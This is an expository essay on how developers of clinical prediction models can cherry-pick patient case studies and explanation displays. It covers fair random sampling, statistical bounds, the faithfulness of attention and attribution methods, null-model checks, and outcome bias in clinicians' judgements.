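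A small audit that finds no problem is therefore only weak evidence that none exists. If 8% of people would expose a provider, a random sample of ten would include none of them 43% of the time. An auditor would need to sample 36 people to have a 95% chance of including at least one.

In a second experiment, Hinns and colleagues tested whether an auditor who doesn't know the random seeds can detect cherry-picking from the quality of the explanations. They ran DiCE 100 times with no restrictions and 100 times with the sensitive facts off limits, averaged each run over the same 500 people, and paired the runs by seed. In 25 of the 100 pairs, the restricted run needed fewer changes on average, even though it had fewer options. This can happen because DiCE stops at the first explanation that works, so its results depend partly on luck, and ruling out some options can lead it to better ones.

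They also prove, more generally, that an outsider cannot determine whether an explanation was cherry-picked if there are no limits on which models, methods and rankings the provider might have used. Any explanation could then be a candidate, and clearing the provider would mean showing that no candidate ranks higher than the one presented. That may require checking every candidate, even though finding a single better one is enough to prove cherry-picking.

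Restricting the type of model can sometimes help. If a provider claims to use a linear model but reports explanations that no linear model could generate, the claim must be false. But this check doesn't detect a provider who picks favourable explanations from those the model could have produced.

Hinns and colleagues conclude that rules fixed in advance are a better safeguard than detection afterwards. Rerunning a provider's code can show that a reported explanation came from the stated procedure, but it can't show that the provider didn't try other procedures and discard them. They recommend that providers disclose every setting, seed and computing budget, either declare seeds beforehand or average over several, and follow standards shared across their field.

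### What carries over to patients

Parts of this argument apply directly to patient cases. A developer also has many possible displays for each patient, and rerunning the code would reproduce the published one without revealing the others. In a close parallel to omittance, developers who see a display before deciding what would count as a good one can praise a high weight on chronic diseases in one patient and a high weight on new complications in the next. They don't need to disguise their criterion, because papers with case studies often state none.

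Hinns and colleagues, however, study the choice among explanations for one person, and they define the honest explanation as the top-ranked one. When developers choose among patients, publishing the top-ranked patient is the problem, because readers need to see a typical patient or, better, the whole range.

Attention maps may also be less faithful to the model than counterfactual explanations. Each candidate explanation in the loan example described a change that would have altered the model's decision, so the bank misled the applicant only by leaving something out. An attention map may highlight a diagnosis in a patient's record that had no effect on the prediction. In that case, choosing the patients fairly would not make the explanations faithful.

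The simulated provider was deliberately hiding the model's use of sex and marital status, whereas most developers are only looking for a clear example. This difference in motive affects how we should judge the developers but not the likelihood ratio, which depends on how they searched, not why. The figures of eight in 100 and 25 in 100 come from one dataset and one program, and there is no reason to expect them in hospital data.

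Hand-picking is easier to avoid with patients than with explanations, because a hospital dataset contains a known number of patients, while nobody can list every explanation that every possible method might generate. Developers can number the patients and have a computer draw some at random, so nobody chooses which patients to show.

### Drawing a fair sample

A developer who wants patient cases to count as evidence can proceed in five steps.

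1. **Name the pool.** The developer reports how many patients were eligible and how many training runs, attention heads and explanation methods were available. They pick one run and one way of making the display before opening any records, or average over all of them.

2. **Fix the criterion.** The developer writes down what a display must show to count as a success. It might have to give substantial weight to a relevant change between two earlier visits, for example. The audit of the census data shows why the criterion must be demanding: under the rule of changing as few facts as possible, so many explanations tied that ranking first meant little.

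3. **Draw the patients at random.** A computer chooses them, using a published seed. If some kinds of patient are rare, the developer can divide the pool into groups, called strata, and draw at random from each. At most about 20% of the MIMIC-IV patients used for DT-BEHRT had three or more visits, so an ordinary sample of 30 would contain about six of them at best. Separate strata for wrong predictions and for patients who recovered would be especially useful, since these are the cases that a search for good examples tends to miss.

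4. **Score every case.** The developer doesn't replace a patient whose record is confusing or whose display is hard to interpret. Ideally, the scoring falls to clinicians who don't know the outcome or whether the prediction was right.

5. **Publish the failures.** The main text gives the number of successes and failures, and an appendix shows every display.

The developer can still discuss one or two cases in detail. Leavitt and Morcos recommend showing where such an example lies in the distribution of all examples. Readers should know, for instance, if a paper's featured example scored higher than 95% of the random sample.

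How many patients are enough? Suppose the developer draws n patients at random and every display succeeds. The true failure rate across the pool could still be above zero. If it is p, the chance of seeing no failures is (1 − p)^n. The usual 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

If a display works for both of two randomly chosen patients, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate is 78%, so it could still fail for more than three-quarters of patients. With no failures, the bound falls to 9.5% for 30 patients and 3% for 100. These figures are exact for independent random draws and don't apply to hand-picked cases. If the sample is stratified, each stratum needs its own bound, because 30 successes among patients with long records don't limit the failure rate among patients with short ones.

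The bound applies only to the criterion the developer set. A hundred successes out of 100 would show that the display nearly always looks right to the scorers, but not that it is faithful or that it would look right on another hospital's records.

Results that include many failures can still be strong evidence that a model reasons over time, though developers may worry that publishing them will make a good model look bad. In the earlier example, even a model that reasons over time gives an unpersuasive display for 40% of patients. Suppose a random sample of 30 has 10 successes and 20 failures. Each success multiplies the odds of reasoning by 30, and each failure multiplies them by 0.40 / 0.98, or about 0.41. Together, the results favour reasoning by nearly 10 million to 1. The exact figure is unreliable because it depends on invented rates and assumes that patients are independent. Under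 the same assumptions, though, seven or more successes in 30 would favour reasoning. A mixed result from a fair sample can therefore be much better evidence than two perfect cases from an unknown pool.

Hidden patient pools can also hurt honest developers. Gao (2022), in *Inference from Selectively Disclosed Data*, models a sender who can drop unfavourable observations from a dataset before showing it to a reader. If the reader knows how much data the sender started with, attempts to mislead fail. If not, senders with a lot of data can discard the unfavourable parts and pass off the rest as a smaller, complete dataset. Senders who have good results and show everything then face undeserved scepticism.

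Ali, Mihm and Siga (2026), in *The Cherry-Picking Trap*, find that someone with good options can benefit from giving up the choice among them. In their worked example, a proposer privately sees eight policies and proposes one, which the other party can evaluate only a quarter of the time. The proposer offers something good for both sides in about 84% of cases, but only 34% of proposals pass because the other party fears cherry-picking. If a random draw picks the policy instead, the other party can accept without checking, and the proposer's average payoff rises by around 55%.

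These are theoretical models of bargaining and persuasion, not studies of medical papers. Still, the parallel is fairly close, because readers of a patient case usually can't inspect the records or rerun the clinical model. A developer whose model does reason over time should want to report a random sample of patients, because that distinguishes it from models that merely have two good cases.

### The reply that cases are "only illustrative"

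Developers can fairly use a patient case to illustrate how a model works, as long as the text doesn't treat the case as proof. A worked example can explain what a display means, just as a textbook can describe a classic presentation of a disease without implying that most patients look like that. But developers can't defend a case as only an illustration if they also draw a conclusion from it, as Li and colleagues did when they wrote that DT-BEHRT had effectively used patterns of disease progression.

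A disclaimer may not be enough either, because people tend to generalise from whatever they see. López-Pérez, Pintér and Sánchez-Mangas (2022), in *Some conditions (not) affecting selection neglect*, tested this with three groups of 62 university students. Each student had a virtual urn in which the share of red balls was equally likely to be 10%, 40% or 60%. A computer drew five balls at a time and showed the student every red ball but only about one in ten of the blue ones. After each of ten rounds, the student guessed the share of red balls.

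Students who knew the exact rule corrected for it well. They guessed 60% red in 31.3% of rounds, close to the one-third of urns for which that answer should be right. Students who knew only that some draws were hidden guessed 60% red in 53.1% of rounds, and those who received no warning did so in 56.6%, so the vague warning made very little difference. It didn't make students more cautious either. They were about as confident as those who knew the rule, and confidence grew over the rounds in all three groups. In *What You See Is All There Is*, Enke likewise found that a substantial fraction of participants treated a selected sample as if it represented the whole population.

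Telling people the size of the pool helps only partly. Farina and colleagues tested their model in an experiment where senders showed one or three pieces of evidence from pools of up to 50, and readers knew the size of the pool. Readers were rightly more sceptical when the pool was larger, but they were still too optimistic in every version of the experiment.

The participants in these experiments judged simple signals, such as coloured balls, not medical records. Clinicians and peer reviewers may be warier, although López-Pérez and colleagues found that training in statistics didn't protect the students in their study. The results suggest that calling a case "illustrative" works much like the vague warning, and that readers need the actual selection rule, such as "We drew these two patients at random from 4,812" or "We looked through about 200 patients and chose the two clearest."

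Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, came much closer to this than most papers with case studies. They traced how one of Anthropic's language models produced its answers to selected prompts. Before presenting any cases, they told readers that their method had given satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, that the published examples were successes, and that these were "undoubtedly a biased sample". In a case study of how the model writes rhyming poetry, they also reported finding signs of planning ahead in about half of the poems they investigated. They gave no exact counts and didn't draw the prompts at random, so readers can't calculate a bound. Readers can still see that the method often fails, which two good patient cases alone wouldn't show.

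## What attention maps and attribution scores show, for one patient and for many

An attention map or a set of attribution scores can misrepresent how a model made its prediction, even if the developers chose the patient at random. The common methods for computing them measure different things, so what they show about a prediction depends on the method used.

### Three ways to compute a display

An attention layer starts with a raw score e_j for each visit or code and converts the scores into weights with a function called softmax:

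α_j = exp(e_j) / Σ_k exp(e_k)

The model then summarises the patient as c = Σ_j α_j h_j, where h_j is the list of numbers that represents visit j.

A high weight means that h_j makes up a large share of the summary. It does not show the direction or size of the visit's effect on the prediction, because both also depend on h_j and on the later layers. Suppose three visits have weights of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and their vectors alone would move the risk score by +0.1, +2 and −1. Their contributions are then +0.07, +0.40 and −0.10, so the visit with 70% of the attention changes the score least. The weights are also relative to the patient's other visits, so a patient's only visit gets a weight of 1, even if it was a routine eye test.

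Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a payoff among players. Here the players are the d inputs in the record, and input i receives

φ_i = Σ_S [ |S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over every set S of the other inputs, and v(S) is the model's output when only the inputs in S are present. The formula averages the change in output from adding input i over every possible order of adding the inputs. The shares add up to the difference between the model's prediction for the patient and its output with no inputs present. SHAP is a widely used family of methods for estimating these shares.

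Most networks can't run on an incomplete record, so developers have to decide how to represent an absent input. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, show that this choice can change the result. One option replaces the absent input with a reference value. Another averages the model's output over patients who share the inputs that are present. The two agree in general only if the inputs are independent, which diagnoses and drugs are not. With averaging, a diabetes code can receive credit even if the model uses only insulin prescriptions, because people with diabetes are more likely to take insulin.

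Gradient methods use the slope of the output with respect to each input. Integrated gradients, a common version, adds up the slopes along a straight path from a baseline x′ to the real record x:

IG_i = (x_i − x′_i) ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + t(x − x′)) / ∂x_i dt

These scores also add up to the difference between the two outputs. *Explainable Transformer Models for Clinical Prediction Tasks on Structured Electronic Health Records*, which presents a model called BERT-LER, uses a vector of zeros as the baseline. No medical code has that vector, and the points along the path don't correspond to real codes either.

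A high Shapley or gradient score means that the input accounts for much of the prediction relative to the chosen reference, not that it caused the illness. *Explainable Machine Learning in Healthcare* (2026), a guide for clinical researchers, warns that an input with a high SHAP value may be a stand-in for something nobody measured.

A high score also doesn't show that the model used change over time. Take two simple models of kidney risk that receive an earlier and a later creatinine reading. One uses only the later reading, and the other subtracts the earlier reading from the later one. With a normal value of 1.0 as the reference for both readings, Shapley values and integrated gradients give the same scores:

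| Readings | Scores if the model uses only the later reading | Scores if the model uses the rise |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0, then 2.2 | 0 and +1.2 | 0 and +1.2 |
| 2.2, then 2.2 | 0 and +1.2 | −1.2 and +1.2 |

The displays are identical for the patient whose kidneys are getting worse. They differ for the patient with stable disease, but the display from the model that tracks change shows an abnormal early reading as lowering that patient's risk. A clinician could easily take that for a mistake and prefer the display from the model that ignores history.

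### Why displays look clinical

Many gradient methods multiply the gradient by the input, so anything absent from the record scores zero. A display for a man with heart failure, diabetes and kidney disease is therefore unlikely to look implausible, because it can highlight only what is in his record. The architecture can further limit what is highlighted. In DT-BEHRT, for example, masked attention lets each chapter token attend only to its own group of diagnoses.

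Some codes would look relevant however the model used them. BERT-LER's strongest predictors of worsening asthma include codes for mild intermittent asthma and for mild, moderate and severe persistent asthma. Its developers take this to mean that any persistent or symptomatic asthma is poorly controlled. That is reasonable, but under that interpretation the model would have looked sensible whichever severity codes ranked highest.

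Attribution scores for laboratory tests are especially hard to interpret. The BERT-LER developers warn that a test's score may partly reflect where and why the test was ordered. They also trained a version of the model on which tests each patient had, without the results. Its AUC for predicting loss of asthma control was 0.676, compared with 0.682 for the full model, and the confidence intervals overlapped heavily. So for this task, a display may highlight an abnormal result for reasons that have little to do with the result itself.

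A display can also look implausible when the model predicts fairly well. When RETAIN predicted anaemia test results, the same developers found that none of its top features had a clear link to anaemia. Its AUC was still 0.80, slightly above the 0.79 of BERT-LER without test results.

Developers sometimes make an explanation look more clinical by filtering out uninformative words. In *Challenges in Explaining Pretrained Clinical Text Classifiers*, Miok, Klemen and colleagues (2025) trained a model on 467 discharge summaries of patients with kidney stones to predict long hospital stays. They explained its predictions with LIME, which deletes random words and fits a simple model to the resulting changes in the prediction. Across 20 summaries, LIME's highest-ranked items included "no", "and", "Your" and stray underscores. After the team filtered out such items, the list featured "pain", "blood",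 "cystoscopy" and "ureteral". The filtered list looks much more like medical reasoning, although the model and its predictions were the same.

Most of the words in such a list may also matter very little. When Miok and colleagues deleted the top ten words one at a time, the model's confidence usually fell sharply after the first one or two deletions. After three or four, further deletions made little difference.

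Different methods often highlight different parts of the input for the same prediction. Sarpong and Commey cite work by Krishna and colleagues that compared six methods on four tasks. The median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5, where 1 would mean identical rankings. *A Comparative Explainability Framework for DeBERTa-v3 in Zero-Shot Medical Abstract Classification* (2026) measures the overlap between two methods as the number of words both selected divided by the number either selected. The average was 0.31 for SHAP and LIME and 0.19 for SHAP and an attention-based method. If each method selected ten words, the first pair would share about five and the second about three.

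Each method measures something slightly different, so such disagreement doesn't prove that every method is wrong. But a developer who shows only one method's display should explain why that method is the right one for testing the claim that the model reasons over time.

Attribution scores can also change when nothing clinically important has changed. LIME randomly chooses which parts of a record to delete, so two runs on the same record can give different scores. SHAP scores can be unstable for patients near a decision boundary, according to *Explainable Machine Learning in Healthcare*, and these are often the patients for whom a doctor would most want an explanation.

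### The dispute over attention

In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) tested attention maps in recurrent networks on a range of language tasks, including two that used hospital discharge summaries. Attention weights often had little correlation with gradient scores or with the effect of deleting a word. They then kept each trained network fixed and replaced its attention weights, first by shuffling them and then by searching for the most different weights that left the prediction nearly unchanged. They usually found very different weights that gave nearly the same prediction. They argued that neither of two contradictory heat maps can be the explanation if both go with the same prediction.

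Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted the result on correlations but objected to the replacement weights. A network learns its attention weights together with its other parameters, so weights inserted afterwards don't belong to any model that training produced. Wiegreffe and Pinter also distinguished *an* explanation from *the* explanation. A prediction may have several valid explanations, so another heat map doesn't refute the original.

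They proposed more demanding tests. The simplest was to give every word the same attention weight and retrain the model. On news articles, this lowered the F1 score (a measure of accuracy that runs from 0 to 1) only from 0.964 to 0.960, so attention was barely needed and its weights could explain little. Attention mattered more on the hospital tasks, where F1 fell from 0.775 to 0.706 for identifying patients with diabetes and from 0.938 to 0.899 for telling chronic from acute anaemia. They also trained eight copies of the model from different random starting points, and the attention weights for patients without diabetes already varied widely between copies.

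Next, they trained complete models to make similar predictions with attention as different as possible from the original's. To see whether the resulting weights contained useful information, they gave them to a simple network that processed each word without its neighbours:

| Source of the weights | F1, diabetes | F1, anaemia |
|---|---|---|
| Equal for all words | 0.404 | 0.873 |
| Learned by the simple network | 0.699 | 0.920 |
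| Original attention model | 0.753 | 0.931 |
| Model trained to attend differently | 0.503 | 0.932 |

For diabetes, the original weights were far more useful than the alternative, which supports the view that they captured something real about which words matter. For anaemia, the alternative did just as well, even though both tasks used notes from the same hospital. Neither task involved following a patient from visit to visit.

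Some later health models would do poorly on the equal-weights test. *SGC-RML* (Wei, Gao and colleagues, 2026) predicts the severity of Parkinson's disease on a movement examination a year ahead. About 95% of the model's attention goes to slowness, tremor and motor fluctuation, which the paper calls "consistent with clinical priors". But removing the attention step raised the average error only from 4.579 to 4.586 points, so the attention that makes the model look clinically sensible adds little accuracy. Wei and colleagues acknowledge that the gain is small and that attention weights are hints rather than causal evidence.

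*Improving the Faithfulness of Attention-based Explanations with Task-specific Information for Text Classification* (2021) describes experiments in which Serrano and Smith removed words in order of importance and recorded how soon the model's decision flipped. Attention multiplied by its gradient identified the important words better than attention alone.

Fan, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *A Practical Guide Towards Interpreting Time-Series Deep Clinical Predictive Models*, found something similar in hospital records. They trained three models on each of three MIMIC-IV tasks and used six methods to explain about 1,000 randomly selected samples. If a method is faithful, removing the inputs it ranks highest should change the prediction a lot, and removing those it ranks lowest should change it little. For comparison, they highlighted inputs at random.

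Integrated gradients and SHAP both beat random highlighting in all nine pairs of model and task. Gradient-weighted attention did so in all six pairs to which it applied, and it beat integrated gradients in four of them. But DeepLIFT, which is also gradient-based, did worse than random highlighting in three of the nine pairs, as did LIME. A developer who used either could have published a display less faithful than random highlighting. The six methods didn't include plain attention weights, which many case studies show, so the good result for gradient-weighted attention isn't evidence that plain weights are faithful.

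*CVTA* (2026) presents an attention model for irregular measurements and tests on PhysioNet patient data whether the variables given the most attention affect its predictions. Blocking the top three raised the mean squared error by 0.0417 (95% confidence interval 0.0415 to 0.0420), so they clearly did. Judging whether attention picked out the most important variables would also require the increase from blocking three at random.

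### Tests with untrained and mistrained models

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) asked whether a saliency map changes when the model contains nothing useful. They ran two tests, mainly on images. In one, they replaced a network's learned parameters with random numbers, starting at the output layer and working down. In the other, they trained a network on randomly shuffled labels until it had memorised over 95% of them, and so it did no better than guessing on new images.

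Plain gradients changed substantially in both tests. Randomizing the network's parameters barely changed the images from another method, guided backpropagation, so those images could not have explained what the network had learned. They resembled the output of an edge detector, a simple program that outlines objects without any training.

When Adebayo and colleagues tested integrated gradients, a bird remained visible in the display after they had randomised several blocks of the network, because the method multiplies the gradients by the input and the input still contained a bird. But the signs of the scores became random almost immediately. The problem was worst for images with mostly empty backgrounds. Health records are similarly sparse, since a patient has only a few of the thousands of possible codes. A heat map that colours codes by strength and ignores sign could therefore look much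 the same after the model has lost everything it learned.

*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) shows that the results of these tests depend on the task and the data. When images contained several objects but only one determined the label, guided backpropagation also passed. So developers can't rely on a method's test results from photographs, or even from a different disease.

*Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) extended the comparison of trained and random models to sparse autoencoders, a newer technique. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites a model's internal state as a combination of a few components, called features, from a large learned set. A language model then describes what activates each feature, and the researchers score how well the description predicts new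 activations. In many settings, features from transformers with random parameters scored about as well as those from trained ones. The scores mostly did not reflect that the random models' features tended to respond to one or a few specific words, while the trained models' features became more abstract in later layers.

### How to run a null comparison

Developers can apply the same logic to patient cases. They start with a random sample of patients and a written criterion for a convincing display, then make three more sets of displays in exactly the same way.

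1. **An untrained model.** The developers keep the architecture and the patients' records but reset every parameter, including the code embeddings and anything from pre-training. If the display still looks convincing, the architecture and the record are enough to produce it.

2. **A model trained on shuffled labels.** They reassign outcomes among the training patients at random and train again. This model can't have learned how illness leads to the outcome. If they keep the pre-trained parameters, it will still have learned which codes tend to occur together, so this version tests only the link to the outcome.

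3. **Another patient's record.** They keep the trained model but replace each patient with someone of similar age and record length in whom the claimed change did not happen. For a claim about worsening kidney disease, this could be a patient whose kidney function was stable or recovered.

Clinicians then score all the displays in random order without knowing which set each came from, and the developers report the share of each set that looked convincing. The developers can also measure similarity directly, for example with a rank correlation that keeps the signs. *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review of ways to evaluate explanations, notes that the shuffled-label test can work for any type of explanation with a suitable measure of similarity.

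Suppose, with invented numbers, that 60% of the trained model's displays look convincing for patients with worsening disease and 55% for patients with stable disease, compared with 35% from an untrained model and 30% from a model trained on shuffled labels. A convincing display is then about 1.7 times as likely from the trained model as from the untrained one (0.60 / 0.35), but only about 1.1 times as likely for worsening disease as for stable disease (0.60 / 0.55). The display therefore depends somewhat on training, but it provides almost no evidence that the model follows progression.

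A model that ignores the order of diagnoses could still do well on all three comparisons. Detecting such a model requires a test that changes the order or timing of events.

### From one patient to a whole cohort

Computing attention maps or attribution scores for every patient avoids hand-picking and shows which patterns are specific to one patient. Some methods are fast enough to make this practical. Fan and colleagues estimated that SHAP would take 300 hours to explain all 137,778 samples in their mortality task, but gradient-weighted attention was about 15 times faster than integrated gradients, which was faster than LIME.

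However, averaging can't make an unfaithful score faithful. If patient i's score is s_i = t_i + b + ε_i, where t_i is the true influence of an input, b is an error common to all patients, and ε_i is random noise, then averaging over many patients removes the noise but leaves b. For example, if an architecture adds 0.3 to the weight of everyone's latest visit, an average over 10,000 patients will be very precise but still 0.3 too high. Averages can also hide real effects. If a drug code raises the predicted risk in half of patients and lowers it equally in the rest, its average score is zero.

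BERT-LER's asthma results illustrate why a pattern that is stable across patients isn't necessarily a faithful account of how the model works. The developers calculated attribution scores for all 4,108 patients in the test set for loss of asthma control. The top predictors matched known risk factors and largely agreed with those of a comparison model, XGBoost. But XGBoost used counts of codes, without the order of events. Since it produced much the same list, the list can't show that BERT-LER follows disease over time.

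#### Attention to visits before dementia

*PROMISE-AD* (Lyu, Hudson and colleagues, 2026) goes further by testing what attention correlates with. Its transformer predicts when people with normal cognition will develop mild cognitive impairment, and when people with that impairment will develop Alzheimer's dementia. The first group had 358 people and 1,589 visits, and the second 661 people and 2,290 visits. The input for each visit includes the measurements, their change since the first visit and the rate of that change.

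In both groups, the latest visit received more attention than earlier ones. Attention also correlated with how close a visit was to the index date (the end of the input history), with how close it was to conversion among people who converted, and with how much their measurements changed. These associations were stronger in the dementia group, though the text gives no coefficients. Lyu and colleagues take this as a sign that the model's representation matches plausible disease progression.

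The three correlations are much less independent than they appear. For a person who converted, the index date is the date of conversion, so the first two correlations use the same distance. Change is measured from the first visit, so it starts at zero and tends to grow as a progressive disease advances. A model that simply attended more to later visits would produce all three correlations. A better analysis would compare visits at the same position in the sequence to see whether those with larger changes received more attention.

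The design also favours the latest visit. During training, the developers randomly dropped earlier visits but never the latest one. The latest visit also enters the patient summary by a separate route that bypasses the attention weights, so the weights don't measure its full influence.

Removing inputs gave better evidence than the attention map. Without the change and rate features, the model's C-index for dementia fell from 0.894 to 0.870. The C-index is the share of comparable pairs of patients in which the one who converted to dementia earlier had the higher predicted risk. This was the largest fall among six ablations, although removing any of the other components also lowered the C-index, to between 0.879 and 0.882. A second measure of accuracy rose slightly, from 0.922 to 0.926. The test set had only 100 people, 40 of whom converted. These results modestly support the claim that the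 model uses change.

#### An atlas of features inside a model

In *TRAIL-UKB*, Antal, Csutora and colleagues (2026) examine a model's internal state across 502,383 participants in UK Biobank, a large health study. They trained a small transformer on 5.1 million first diagnoses and used sparse autoencoders to extract 7,712 features. For each feature, they compiled a card describing which diagnoses activate it and in what circumstances.

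Their main safeguard is a comparison with what the diagnoses alone would predict. A feature that responds to reflux will often occur in people with gastritis, simply because the two conditions go together. For each feature f, the team calculated an expected rate for every context b:

Q_f(b) = Σ_t π_ft B_t(b)

Here π_ft is the share of the feature's activation that falls on diagnosis t, and B_t(b) is how often context b normally accompanies that diagnosis. For one reflux feature, the expected share with gastritis or duodenitis was 31.2%, but the observed share was 99.6%, so the feature was specific to reflux patients who also had one of those conditions.

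The team then checked this by editing records. Adding an earlier gastritis diagnosis switched the feature on in 98.4% of 128 records. In another 128 records, the feature was active at the start. Only 42 of these had an earlier diagnosis to delete, and deleting it switched the feature off in 41 of them. The other 86 records were unchanged and remained active, so activation across the full set fell from 100% to 68.0%.

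Another feature came from record-keeping, though it looked seasonal. It responded to self-reported illnesses dated July 1, which the database appears to fill in when the real date is unknown. Moving those events to June 15 switched the feature off completely. In a single patient's heat map, a reader could easily have mistaken a highlighted July diagnosis for a meaningful event in the course of a disease.

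The atlas is weaker evidence of longitudinal reasoning than its size might suggest. The largest family, 2,037 of the 7,167 features with enough data, simply indicates particular diagnoses. Heap and colleagues found something similar in random networks, where features often responded to single words, and in this model every word is already a medical term. The comparison representations in *TRAIL-UKB* all came from the trained transformer, so features from an untrained one would be worth adding.

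Simple rules described the diagnosis indicators almost perfectly, with a median correlation score of 1.00. The median was only 0.32 for features that depended on other diagnoses and their timing, which are the features most relevant to longitudinal reasoning. The reflux feature isn't one of these, because its rule requires gastritis in the patient's history but not at any particular time.

The features also varied when the team repeated the extraction on the same transformer. Of those with enough activations, 53% appeared in at least two of three runs and 37% in all three. The team chose five features to discuss in detail, to illustrate different kinds of interpretation. All five appeared in all three runs, so they are more reliable than a typical feature.

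Antal and colleagues are careful about most of this. They treat the atlas as one possible breakdown of the model and note that it covers one small transformer and one cohort. They also say it would take a study with clinicians to test whether the cards are more useful than simpler summaries. The input contains only the first occurrence of each diagnosis and omits most information about severity and treatment, so the atlas can't show whether a model follows a disease that gets worse under the same diagnosis code.

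## How a written account adds reasoning the model may not have done

Attention maps and attribution scores assign numbers to entries in a patient's record. In most case studies, the model's developers then turn those numbers into sentences about the patient's illness. Language models can also write their own accounts of how they reached an answer. Both kinds of account can contain reasoning that had no part in producing the prediction.

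### One display, told twice

Suppose a model estimates a patient's risk of several conditions over the next year and uses one shared set of attention weights for all of them. For an invented 67-year-old woman, it puts the risk of heart failure at 31% and gives these weights:

| Visit | Entry | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| March 2021 | High blood pressure | 0.06 |
| March 2021 | Cataract | 0.11 |
| November 2021 | Type 2 diabetes | 0.09 |
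| November 2021 | Swollen ankles | 0.14 |
| June 2022 | Atrial fibrillation (an irregular heartbeat) | 0.22 |
| June 2022 | Furosemide (a drug that removes fluid) | 0.17 |
| June 2022 | Urinary infection | 0.13 |
| June 2022 | Breathlessness | 0.08 |

In January 2023 she develops heart failure. A case study in the usual style might read:

> The model recognised the patient's early cardiovascular risk from her high blood pressure and diabetes. It tracked the build-up of fluid as her ankles swelled, and identified atrial fibrillation and the need for furosemide as signs that her heart was beginning to fail. Seven months later, she developed heart failure.

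A bare report of the same display might read:

> The model estimated this patient's risk of heart failure at 31%, compared with an average of 12% in the test set. Entries from the latest visit had 60% of the attention weight. Atrial fibrillation had the largest single weight (0.22). A cataract and a urinary infection together had 0.24, more than high blood pressure and diabetes together (0.15). We did not test whether removing or reordering any entry changes the estimate. We chose this patient from 140 whom the model had correctly flagged.

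The first version was written with the outcome already known. If the woman had developed kidney failure instead, the same weights would have supported a different story. High blood pressure and diabetes are the leading causes of chronic kidney disease, failing kidneys retain fluid, and the urinary infection would have become part of the explanation.

The writer also supplied the medical links. The table doesn't connect the furosemide to the swollen ankles, or either of them to the heart. These links are reasonable, but they come from the writer's medical training. The DT-BEHRT paper does the same when it joins a bypass code to a later code for coronary disease and calls the result a progression.

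The written account leaves out the cataract and the infection, although they had almost a quarter of the weight. A reader who saw them might wonder whether the model gives some weight to whatever happens to be in the record.

The verbs in the first version add claims that nobody tested. "Tracked" implies that the model compared the woman's condition at one visit with her condition at another, but a model that treated her record as an unordered list could produce the same weights. "Recognised" her risk implies that high blood pressure raised the estimate, but an attention weight doesn't show whether a factor raised or lowered it. "Gave a weight of 0.14 to" is accurate. The missing tests listed in the second version could still show that the first version is true.

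### What knowing the outcome does to a judgement

Readers of a case study usually know the outcome too, and experiments on doctors suggest that this affects their judgement. In *Effect of outcome on physician judgments of appropriateness of care*, Caplan, Posner and Cheney (1991) asked 112 anaesthesiologists to judge the care in 21 cases in which a patient was injured. The researchers wrote a second version of each case, changing only whether the injury was temporary or permanent. The share of "appropriate" ratings fell by 31 percentage points when a temporary injury was made permanent, and rose by 28 when a permanent injury was made temporary.

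A newer experiment included doctors who didn't learn the outcome at all. Plaum, Visser and colleagues (2024), in *Using case vignettes to study the presence of outcome, hindsight, and implicit bias*, gave 191 Dutch physicians four emergency cases and randomly varied the ending. In three of the four, the ending changed how many physicians called the care adequate:

| Case | Bad outcome | No outcome given | Good outcome |
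|---|---|---|---|
| Abdominal pain | 44% | 84% | 88% |
| Trauma | 9% | 31% | 43% |
| Chest pain | 5% | 8% | 24% |

The chest-pain case is the closest parallel to a patient case study. The researchers had chosen it as an example of poor care, yet a good outcome tripled the share of physicians who judged the care adequate. A correct prediction may likewise make a poor method of reaching it look sound. The outcome made no difference in the fourth case, a headache that the doctor had managed very well, so the effect may be weaker when quality is easy to see.

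Plaum and colleagues also measured hindsight bias, the tendency to think afterwards that an outcome was more predictable than it was. Physicians who knew that the abdominal-pain patient had done badly put the chance of a bad outcome at 32.4% on average, compared with 14.9% among those who didn't know the ending. Someone who reads that a woman developed heart failure will probably see her swollen ankles as a clearer warning than they would have seemed at the time.

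Explaining a judgement doesn't seem to remove the effect of knowing the outcome. In *Does Knowledge of Clinical Case Outcome Influence Supervisor Evaluation of Resident Clinical Reasoning?* (Van Sassen, Mamede and colleagues, 2025), 62 supervisors graded trainee doctors' decisions in six ambiguous cases. Identical decisions scored 6.26 out of 10 when the patient recovered and 5.25 when the patient came to harm, with a pass mark of 6. The supervisors then wrote feedback and graded again, and their scores didn't change significantly. About 97% of their comments were about the diagnostic process rather than the outcome, although only the outcome differed between the two versions of each case.

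Doctors can find different reasoning in the same written work-up. In *Is bias in the eye of the beholder?* (Zwaan, Monteiro and colleagues, 2017), 37 physicians read eight cases and used a list to identify cognitive biases in them. They reported 3.45 biases per case when the ending implied a wrong diagnosis and 1.75 when it implied a right one. They barely agreed on which biases were present, scoring between 0.000 and 0.044 on a measure where 1 is complete agreement.

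The doctors in these four experiments were judging other doctors and saw no model output. But an attention map leaves at least as much room for interpretation as a description of a colleague's decisions, so the effect probably also occurs when doctors judge a model.

### How explanations persuade clinicians

Clinicians tend to prefer explanations in prose. In *Explainable AI for Clinical Outcome Prediction*, Hou and Wang (2025) showed 32 clinicians, mostly nurses, four kinds of explanation for a model that predicts death in hospital from admission notes. Fifteen ranked written reasons first, twelve chose words highlighted by LIME, and none chose attention highlights. No one rated the written reasons as hard to understand or unreasonable.

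GPT-4, a separate language model from the one that made the predictions, wrote those reasons. Hou and Wang gave it the admission note and the predicted outcome and asked for the top three reasons for and against that outcome. GPT-4 had no information about how the first model worked, so its reasons could match that model's actual reasons only by coincidence. The clinicians therefore preferred the explanations with the weakest connection to the prediction. Hou and Wang had also screened the examples for obvious errors, which may have made all four methods look better than they are.

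The attention highlights, by contrast, came directly from the predicting model, and 21 participants complained that they had little relevance to the outcome. Some objected to highlighted words such as "of" and "with". One participant judged the method by its plausibility, praising it for highlighting "cardiac" and "received CPR" because "my brain thinks those are important too".

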